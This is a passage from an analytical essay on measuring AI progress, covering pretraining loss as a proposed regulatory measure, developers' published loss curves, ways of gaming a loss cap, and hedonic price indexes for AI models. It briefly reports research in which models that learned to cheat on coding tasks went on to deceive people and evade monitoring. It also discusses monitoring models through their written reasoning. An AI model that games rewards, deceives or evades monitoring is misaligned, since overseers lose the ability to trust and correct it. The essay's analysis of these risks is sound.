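| 90% prose, 9.9% code, 0.1% proofs | 1.90 | 1.86 | 2% |
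| One third of each | 1.50 | 1.18 | 22% |
| Code only | 1.00 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Proofs only | 1.50 | 0.75 | 50% |

### A rate measured on Wikipedia and newspaper text

Converting a fall in loss at fixed compute into a compute multiplier requires knowing how loss falls as compute grows. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the fall and this relationship together from published results. The widely quoted figure of about threefold growth in the multiplier each year comes from their study.

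They collected perplexities on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two test corpora that researchers had used for many years. The results came from around 200 papers, plus 25 models that they evaluated themselves. Of more than 400 models, 231 had all the information the study needed, and these dated from 2012 to 2023. The analysis starts from the scaling law behind the Chinchilla recipe,

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

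where N is now the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that no model can get below. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data, both growing exponentially with the publication date. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of "effective" parameters and "effective" data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If each doubled every 16 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8 months.

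The central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose among them by how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. In the chosen version, each corpus has its own A and B, but all of them share one rate of progress, so the estimate wouldn't show whether methods had improved faster on one corpus than another. The chosen version also keeps α and β constant, which assumes that new methods don't change how steeply loss falls with scale. Versions that allowed such changes predicted almost as well.

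The assumption matters for the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. In their summary for Epoch AI, the researchers equated the transformer's arrival with almost two years of progress, or a little under an 8-fold gain at their average rate. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave an 846-fold gain when extrapolated to the scale of a notable model in 2025.

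WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles that the site's editors rated "good" or "featured". The usual version of Penn Treebank is about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* stories from 1989, with every number replaced by the same symbol, so a model gets no credit for predicting which number appears. The rate of 2.8 times a year therefore measures progress at predicting encyclopedia articles and business journalism, and computer code has almost no weight in it. Ho and colleagues chose these corpora so they could compare old models with new ones, which is also the usual reason for keeping an old basket of goods in a price index. The estimate also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining.

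### Pachocki's case for loss

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use loss as a common measure. He based his argument on the equivalence of prediction and compression, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work on information. A program that uses a model's probabilities can store a token of probability p in about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. A model with a loss of 0.904 can store a million tokens in about 163 kilobytes, and one with a loss of 0.876 can store them in about 158.

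To save those 5 kilobytes, the model has to find more of the patterns in the text. In source code, these include how a function will behave and what the programmer is trying to do. Pachocki thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus. On this view, loss measures the common source of all the skills, so the weight given to each one matters much less.

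According to a Weights & Biases article on GPT-4.5's training, the OpenAI team also thought of pretraining as compression and therefore preferred loss to benchmarks. Small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model can do, according to the same article.

Suppose a problem has ten independent steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 90% a step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Its loss per step falls from 0.69 to 0.11 to 0.01. A benchmark of these problems would show almost no progress while the model went from 10% to 50% a step, but the loss would fall the whole way. This is the best argument for loss as a research measure. Loss shows improvement before the model can solve any task, and a test corpus doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. The drawback is that going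 from 90% to 99% a step takes the model from failing most problems to solving nearly all of them, but lowers the loss by less than 0.1.

Pachocki's proposal also concerns safety. As Kaplan summarises it, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki's earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), helps to explain why pretraining matters for monitoring. It states that OpenAI mainly monitors models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, and that better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning.

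Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss covers gains from efficiency as well as scale. Better methods let developers do more with the same compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

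### OpenAI's published losses

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, counted 13 models and described the test set as a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 and GPT-4.5 about 0.876. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses.

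Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio at 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend.

The test set gives all of its weight to code from a single company. This is a defensible choice for a limit on AI systems that do AI research, because such systems would do that kind of work. It would be a poor basis for claims about AI capability in law or medicine. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it, since recent models train with more emphasis on code. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges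 how little held-out data it used.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, gives some evidence on Ord's point from other models. It measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using only text from after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and using one instead of another hardly changed the study's conclusions. Individual datasets within each mix agreed less closely. So the weight given to each kind of text may matter little when models improve on all of them together. Any index works well in that situation, but it would end if a developer began training models specifically to score well on the index.

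The published curve also can't show how much of the fall came from better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that the simplest explanation for the break in 2026 is already public, namely that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. For 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the gains to more compute and data, and the rest to new algorithms.

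Without compute figures, anyone who converts the losses into a compute multiplier has to take the shape of the curve from another source. One year at the 2026 pace would take a loss of 0.90 to 0.744. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that, for small transformers on web text, the part of the loss above the floor E falls in proportion to C<sup>−0.093</sup>, where C is compute. If the same relationship holds here, the year's progress equals about 8 times more compute with a floor of 0, and about 200 times more with a floor of 0.5. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. Ho and colleagues found that leaving the floor out made little difference to their own rate, but they had parameter counts and dataset sizes for every model and could fit the exponents to them.

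### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. According to 机器之心, the curve runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on general capability.

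Each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good results to teach a model to solve scientific problems, write code and carry out long tasks. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, an internal Anthropic index of general capability. The next table gives his figures, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The perplexities are calculated from the losses.

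| Model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

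Kaplan's other two objections are about what would happen if developers had to keep their loss above a limit. They could change the measured loss by altering how they set up training or format the test. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pretraining. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, connects the concern about reinforcement learning to research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

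### How much does loss miss?

A supporter of loss can answer that Pachocki never proposed using it alone, and that pretraining still accounts for much of the progress. In his study, Ivanov quantifies this by predicting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the loss of its base model (the model after pretraining) and the date of its final release. Loss and release date together explain 90% of the variation in scores among 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026.

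At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models of the same period improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress if the result also holds for the leading closed models, though he considers that far from certain. He adds that halving the speed may still be worthwhile.

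The true effect of a cap could be smaller than that, because the 52% comes from a period without one, when developers divided their money freely between pretraining and later stages. Under a cap, they would move the pretraining money to the stages that still produced gains, which is the third drawback Kaplan describes.

Between GPT-4o and o3, capability rose while loss barely moved. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index shows a break in its trend at that time. On 5 December three METR researchers offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and both indexes let a model write as much as it needs. Better use of that output can raise benchmark scores without any change in the base model's loss, and OpenAI's models have differed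 over time in how much they relied on extra output and how much on lower loss.

If that is right, loss and benchmark scores measure two partly separate inputs to capability, and a trend in one needn't appear in the other. But the missing break is weaker evidence against loss than it looks, because the distance between two scores on a capability index depends on the formula behind the scale, and neither measure has a unit that everyone has to accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, made a related point about Pachocki's graph in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who set a loss limit of 0.7 today would have little idea which capabilities it permitted.

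### Tokenizers and comparability

Loss is an average over tokens, and developers split text into tokens in different ways. According to *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a developer can reduce a model's perplexity just by changing the size of its vocabulary, so figures based on different vocabularies aren't comparable. Mowshowitz asks whether OpenAI corrected its curve for this, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o used a newer one.

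The next table shows the effect on an invented corpus of 900,000 characters of prose and 300,000 characters of code. The newer tokenizer packs more code into each token. The two models are equally good in that they assign the same total probability to the whole text.

| | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Prose tokens | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Code tokens | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Total loss on prose, summed over tokens | 400,000 | 400,000 |
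| Total loss on code, summed over tokens | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Code's share of tokens | 33% | 27% |
| Loss per token | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| Loss per character | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The loss per token rises by 9%, although the predictions are the same. Code's weight falls from 33% to 27%, so the tokenizer partly determines the weights as well as the unit.

Dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the text makes losses comparable across tokenizers, because that number doesn't depend on the model. Each kind of text is then weighted by its length. Ivanov normalised his losses in a similar way. Ho and colleagues tested different tokenizers and got broadly the same results, so tokenizer differences are easier to correct for than the omission of reinforcement learning.

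A common corpus is harder to arrange. If OpenAI published its test code, other developers could train on it, and the scores would become meaningless. If it keeps the code private, others have to use their own and can compare only slopes, as Kaplan does. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed Pachocki's data, called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons between a single company's models are good enough to begin with. An outside body could keep a secret corpus and test everyone's base models on it, but its choice of text would set the weights. Publishing the loss on each kind of text separately would let readers apply their own weights.

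### Can developers raise their loss on purpose?

Developers who train for a benchmark try to score well, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make their models look worse than they are, which is easy to do. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite no matter how capable it is.

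A less obvious trick would be to mix the model's predictions with random noise. If a developer multiplied every probability by 0.9 and spread the remaining 10% evenly over the vocabulary, the loss would rise by at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and by nearly that much on ordinary text. At the 2026 pace, this would hide about eight months of OpenAI's progress. The model's most likely token would always stay the same, and the developer could remove the noise after the test. An inspector with access to the model and its code could detect this, but one who sees only the reported loss could not.

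Changes to the training itself would be harder to catch. A developer could leave some kinds of text out of pretraining and train on them in a later stage, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Someone would then have to define where pretraining ends, and developers would have a reason to dispute the definition.

Kaplan proposes tracking several measures instead of loss alone, including general capability after all stages of training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offers to share data with OpenAI and others. If each measure had its own limit, nobody would need to average them, because a developer would have to stop at whichever limit it reached first. Regulators would still have to set each limit, and choosing a strict one for evading monitoring and a loose one for research speed would reflect priorities just as weights do.

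## Reading weights from AI prices

Pretraining loss weights each skill by how much text people write about it. Prices provide another set of weights that nobody has to choose. If better coding raises a model's price more than better mathematics does, buyers are in effect giving coding more weight. Economists have a standard method for estimating such weights from price lists, and the same calculation shows how fast the price of a given level of quality falls.

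### From cars to language models

In 1961 the economist Zvi Griliches studied US car prices for a committee reviewing the government's price statistics. Cars had become more expensive, but they had also become heavier and more powerful, so part of the price increase paid for a better car. Griliches regressed the logarithm of each car's price on its horsepower, weight, length and features such as automatic transmission. The regression estimated how much each characteristic added to the price, and how much the price of a car with unchanged characteristics had risen. An index built this way is called a hedonic index. Economists later did the same for computers, using clock speed, memory and disk storage, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted a hedonic index for them in the mid-1980s.

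For AI models, skill scores take the place of horsepower:

$$\ln p_{jt}=\alpha+\sum_i\beta_i\,x_{ij}+\delta_t+\varepsilon_{jt}.$$

Here p<sub>jt</sub> is the price of model j in month t, x<sub>ij</sub> is the model's score on skill i, and ε<sub>jt</sub> is the part of the price that the formula doesn't explain. The coefficient β<sub>i</sub> is the rise in log price when skill i improves by one unit and the other skills stay the same. The month effect δ<sub>t</sub> is the same for every model on sale that month. If it falls by 0.69 in a year, a model with the same scores costs half as much at the end of the year as at the start.

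The regression coefficients, divided by their sum, can serve as weights. Suppose each skill is measured by the logarithm of effective compute, and the coefficients are 0.30 for coding, 0.15 for mathematics and 0.05 for factual recall. Doubling effective compute for coding multiplies the price by 2<sup>0.30</sup>, a 23% increase. The weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With multipliers of 16 for coding, 4 for mathematics and 1 for factual recall, the weighted geometric mean is 8, compared with 4 when the weights are equal.

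### Valuations, costs and markups

Sherwin Rosen explained in 1974 what such coefficients measure. In a competitive market, buyers choose the product at which a little more quality would cost exactly what it is worth to them, and sellers choose the one at which it would earn exactly what it costs to provide. The slope of the price schedule at the chosen product therefore equals both the buyer's valuation of a small improvement and the seller's cost of providing it. But buyers who chose other products may value the same improvement very differently.

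As a result, a skill that everyone needs can have a coefficient near zero. If a cheap round of fine-tuning makes any model better at coding, competing sellers will all do it and none can charge extra, however much programmers depend on that skill. A skill that few people want can still have a large coefficient if it is expensive to provide. For example, if recalling more facts takes a larger model, and larger models cost more to run, a model's price will rise with its recall.

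Margins also affect prices, since a few companies make the strongest models and can charge well above cost. Ariel Pakes argued in 2003 that when sellers have market power, the coefficient on a desirable characteristic need not be positive. A feature may appeal mainly to customers whom many sellers compete for, and that competition can lower the margin by more than the feature adds to cost. The regression also omits qualities the scores don't measure, such as speed, reliability and reputation, so the weights on skills correlated with those qualities include their effect on price.

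### Unstable coefficients

The separate weights are also hard to estimate, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. For example, models A, B and C might have coding and mathematics scores of (1, 1), (2, 2.2) and (3, 2.8). A costs $1 and C costs $4. The next table shows the coefficients that fit all three prices exactly, for different prices of B. Each coefficient is the number of times the price doubles when the corresponding score rises by one unit.

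| Price of model B | Coefficient on coding | Coefficient on mathematics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.85 | 1.34 | −0.38 | 0.96 |
| $2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| $2.30 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| $2.52 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

At $2.00 all the weight is on coding, and at $2.52 it is all on mathematics. At $1.85, buyers appear to pay less for a model that is better at mathematics. The sum of the two weights barely changes, so the prices clearly show the value of being better at both skills but give little information on how to divide that value between them.

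A real regression would have far more than three models, but correlated scores would still make its coefficients less precise. If two benchmarks' scores have correlation r, the standard errors of the coefficients are 1/√(1 − r²) times as large as with uncorrelated benchmarks, or 3.2 times at a correlation of 0.95. Noise in the scores also shifts weight between closely related benchmarks towards whichever one measures its skill more precisely, whatever the buyers want. An analyst could stabilise the weights by merging related benchmarks or penalising unequal coefficients, but both bring back the judgement that the regression was supposed to replace.

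No published study appears to have regressed the prices of AI models on several benchmark scores at once. Missing scores are one obstacle. In the data that Zhu collected for *The Price of Intelligence*, only about 8% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark have a score, so a regression on ten benchmarks would have to drop nearly every model. Zhu therefore condensed the scores into one capability number per model and used prices to estimate only the value of that number. The scores themselves determine how much each benchmark counts towards it. Existing studies do estimate another part of the regression, the fall in price at constant quality.

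### Three ways to measure the same fall

Suppose three models are on sale in year one. In year two, three better models go on sale, and the old ones stay on the market at their old prices.

| Model | Capability | Price in year one | Price in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 3 | $8 | $8 |
| D | 2 | – | $2 |
| E | 3 | – | $4 |
| F | 4 | – | $8 |

A matched-model index tracks the price of each unchanged product, so it uses only A, B and C and shows no change. A study that tracks the cheapest model reaching a fixed score finds that the price of capability 2 has halved from $4 to $2, and that the price of capability 3 has also halved.

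The hedonic index lies between them. With one capability score per model, the month effects satisfy

$$\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}=\text{change in average log price}-\beta\times\text{change in average capability}.$$

The average log price is the same in both years, while average capability rises from 2 to 2.5. In the fitted line, each unit of capability multiplies the price by 1.74, so half a unit multiplies it by about 1.32. The price at constant quality has therefore fallen by 24%. The fall is smaller than 50% because the regression counts the old models at their old prices, whether or not anyone still buys them. If every customer moved to D, E and F, and the regression weighted models by use, it would show a fall of 50%.

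AI developers mostly improve their products this way, by releasing a better model at about the same price. Processor prices behaved similarly. An earlier study by Byrne and colleagues, which Zhu cites, found that the official US matched-model index missed much of the fall in processor prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses matched models, without hedonic adjustment, for software in its consumer price index.

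### Zhu's price index

Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected 21,024 prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, from February 2024 to August 2026. Most come from old versions of Artificial Analysis's pages saved by the Internet Archive. They are list prices for text and code through APIs, averaged at a ratio of three input tokens to one output token.

Zhu built the capability scale from 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, using item response theory, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. He first estimated the scale on ten long-lived benchmarks, called anchors, and then fitted the others to it. He converted each score to log-odds and assumed that all the log-odds were equally noisy. A benchmark's weight is therefore proportional to the square of its discrimination and doesn't depend on the model's score, so a benchmark that a model has almost mastered keeps its full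 weight. Under Epoch AI's original least-squares formula, that benchmark would have lost nearly all its weight.

Five hundred models have both prices and scores. Zhu ran the regression on a 13-month window of data, kept the change between the last two months, then moved the window forward a month and repeated the process. He chained these monthly changes together. This method lets the price of capability change over time. When he treated the capability estimates as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times as much in the last.

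From January 2025 to July 2026, the log price per token at constant capability fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). The matched-model indexes fell by 0.07 a year, or 7%. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but their gain in capability was worth 0.58 a year, which gives the net decline of 0.51. The whole decline therefore came from better models, as in the example above.

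Half of the fall came in two months of 2025. In February the index fell mainly because of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and in September because of the small versions of GPT-5. From January to July 2026 it didn't fall at all. Because the fall was concentrated in a few months, the yearly rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. Starting one month later lowers it to 0.43, and adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, the figure in the paper's first version. Zhu dropped August because its prices came from live pages instead of archived ones and mostly belonged to different listings, so the fall that month was due to the change of source.

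### The price of an uncertain quality score

Unlike horsepower, which is measured, a capability score is an estimate, so the estimated rate of price decline depends on how the regression handles error in the scores. Zhu compared three treatments. The simplest uses each estimate as if it were exact. Regression calibration pulls imprecise estimates towards the average of the models that appeared in the same month. The treatment he had chosen in advance, plausible values, draws 20 possible capabilities for each model from the range its scores allow and combines the results. The draws contain random variation unrelated to price, which reduces the slope of the line between price and capability to about 0.6 of its value and makes prices appear to fall more slowly.

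He also checked whether the ten anchors worked the same way for models from every release year. If newer models had trained on a benchmark's questions, they would score better on it than their general capability predicts. Six of the nine anchors he could test showed a pattern consistent with this, although models from different years also differ in other ways. He then re-estimated everything without those six.

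| Treatment of error | Yearly fall in log price, all ten anchors (95% interval) | Without the six suspect anchors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Across the six combinations, the rate ranges from 0.34 to 0.89, equivalent to a fall of 29% to 59% a year. All six show a faster fall than the matched-model index, but two of the three intervals estimated without the suspect anchors include zero.

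Removing the six anchors left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it cut the rate by at least half under the last two treatments. The average gain in capability barely changed, while the median extra price of a model one standard deviation more capable fell from 2.7 times to 1.6 times when Zhu treated the estimates as exact. This premium shrank over time with all ten anchors but grew with the remaining four.

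A hedonic index multiplies a price by a distance on the capability scale, so both the order of the models and the distances between them must be right. Lewis's criticism that the formula behind a capability scale determines its intervals is therefore more damaging here than for a compute multiplier, which depends only on the order. The audit shows that two indexes can rank models in the same order but give rates of price decline that differ by a factor of two. It can't show which rate is correct, because the list of suspect benchmarks comes from Zhu's own test.

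### Usage weights and the price of a task

Zhu's main index counts every listing equally, because public sources don't show how much customers spent on each model over the whole period. For 56 models he found archived usage data from OpenRouter for 2025. Their log price at constant capability fell by 1.94 a year (about 7-fold) when each model counted equally and by 3.07 (about 22-fold) when he weighted models by their share of tokens. Customers presumably moved to the models that offered more for the money, as in the example with models A to F. The intervals (1.05 to 2.80 and 1.70 to 4.06) overlap, and the models that developers use through one marketplace may not be typical. Even the unweighted fall in this group was almost four times as fast as in the main index.

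A price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. A reasoning model may charge less per token than its predecessor and still cost more, because it writes far more before answering. Zhu therefore multiplied each model's price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. One version of the resulting index rose by 0.31 a year in logs, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48, but all three intervals included zero, so the result was inconclusive.

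The token counts are the main weakness, since Artificial Analysis measured them only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, so the index can't reflect changes in how many tokens a model uses. The first version of the paper reported that the quality-adjusted price per task had fallen, but he has withdrawn that result.

### The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

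Most studies of AI prices don't use capability scales. They pick a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it, much as Scher tracked the least compute needed to reach each level of the Intelligence Index.

Epoch AI did this in 2025 with six benchmarks and found that prices had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. The figures depend heavily on where each comparison starts. The slowest and fastest declines both end with Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that cost $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024. The slowest is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a programming test, and starts a year and a half earlier at $3.25. The fastest is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and starts seven months earlier at $7.50. Epoch AI cautioned that the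 fastest declines were the most recent and so less certain to continue.

The estimated fall in cost also depends on how the line is fitted. An analysis on the forum LessWrong of inference costs for hard coding tasks fitted the same data from one benchmark in three ways. The cost's halving time was 2.43 when the line minimised errors in cost, 1.03 when it minimised errors in date, and 1.41 when it minimised perpendicular distance. Over a period in which the first line showed a 10-fold fall, the second would show a fall of about 230-fold.

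In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. They ran a separate regression for each of three benchmarks, with the benchmark's score as the only measure of quality. Their main sample left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. They summarise the range as 5- to 10-fold. On SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

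Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of a given level of performance fell faster at higher levels. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of scores in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. An average over the bands would therefore depend on how many high scores it included.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate based on the cost per question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. A shorter summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), reported a fall of 7 to 10 times a year for games and 16 to 19 times for mathematics. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents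 less than 18 months later.

The decline also slows with time. In the first months after a model reaches a score, the cost falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it. A study of recent, high scores will therefore find a faster fall than a study of old ones, even if the underlying technology improves at a constant rate.

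The OECD has built something closer to an official price index, based on models' characteristics, prices and providers. Zhu reports that its overall index, which covers several kinds of AI model weighted by an assumed pattern of demand, fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. That is a fall of about 0.88 a year in logs, near the top of Zhu's range, but the OECD figure covers an earlier period and a wider set of products.

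The next table converts all these estimates to the factor by which the price falls in a year.

| Estimate | What it holds constant | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | The model | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.07× |
| Zhu, hedonic | Capability score | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7× (1.4× to 2.4×) |
| Zhu, 56 models, equal weights | Capability score | 2025 | 7× |
| Zhu, 56 models, weighted by tokens | Capability score | 2025 | 22× |
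| OECD | Model characteristics | March 2023 – January 2025 | 2.4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
| Epoch AI, price per token | Score on one benchmark | Late 2021 – early 2025 | 9× to 900× |
| Roodman, cost per question | Score on one benchmark | Since 2023 | 13× |

Tracking the cheapest model explains only part of the gap between Zhu's figure and the last three. He found that the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability fell 1.6-fold a year when the level was the January 2025 median, and 2.3-fold when it was the 75th percentile. The estimates also cover different periods, and his index found no decline in 2026. They measure quality differently too. Zhu's score draws on many benchmarks, and a small model can match an older, larger one on a single benchmark without matching it on most others. Epoch AI's *How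 persistent is the inference cost burden* raises the same concern. Small models trained on a larger model's output do unusually well on benchmarks but seem to be more brittle in general, so part of the measured fall in price may be an artefact of the tests.

### From prices to algorithmic progress

A fall in prices is not a compute multiplier, although forecasters may be tempted to use it as one. The price of a task is the product of four terms:

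$$\text{price per task}=N\times f\times c\times\mu,$$

where N is the number of tokens the model uses, f is the number of operations per token, c is the cost of an operation and μ is the ratio of price to cost. Better hardware lowers c, and competition lowers μ. Better algorithms can lower N and f. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes the fall in prices to both competition and efficiency without dividing it between them.

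Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Because anyone can run an open-weight model, they expected its price to stay close to the cost of the chips, with little profit margin to shrink. They estimated the decline for these models separately and then adjusted for hardware, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year.

| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
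|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

They attribute the last row, about 3 times a year, to algorithms, in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation. The estimate depends on which models they include. When they used every open-weight model instead of only those that improved on earlier ones, the adjusted rate was 1.9 for competition mathematics and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond. A rate of 0.85 would mean that algorithms had become slightly less efficient, but its interval, 0.4 to 1.7, includes 1, which is no change.

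The rate of 3 times a year resembles the widely quoted one from Ho and colleagues, but theirs describes the compute needed to train a model, and this one describes the cost of running it. Training compute doesn't appear in the formula for the price of a task, and the two can move in opposite directions. A developer that uses extra compute on distillation gets a small model that is cheap to run, so the price falls even though training took more compute. Halving the compute needed to train a model of the same size and quality doesn't change the cost of running it, so the price may stay the same.

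List prices also differ from what customers pay. Providers give discounts for repeated text, for work that can wait and for large commitments, and Zhu notes that one model had three different prices at its release, depending on the seller. If discounts have grown, the prices customers pay have fallen faster than these studies show. Providers can also sell below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in prices may come from a subsidy that will end.

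Token use matters most at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the cost of running the best model available on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the cost of any fixed score was falling. In their example, tokens become 10 times cheaper, but the model needs 100 times as many to gain one more percentage point, so the best score costs 10 times as much as before. A customer who always buys the best model can therefore face rising bills in a year when every price index falls.

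## How far headline rates move when the weights change

Changing the weights sometimes moves a published rate tenfold and sometimes hardly at all. For the geometric mean, a short formula explains the difference.

### The arithmetic of reweighting

With multipliers of 16 for coding, 4 for mathematics and 1 for factual recall, a weighted mean can be anything from 1 to 16. To see where a given set of weights falls in that range, let x<sub>i</sub> be the logarithm of skill i's multiplier, n the number of skills and w<sub>i</sub> the weights, which add up to 1. Then

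$$\ln G=\bar{x}+n\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,x).$$

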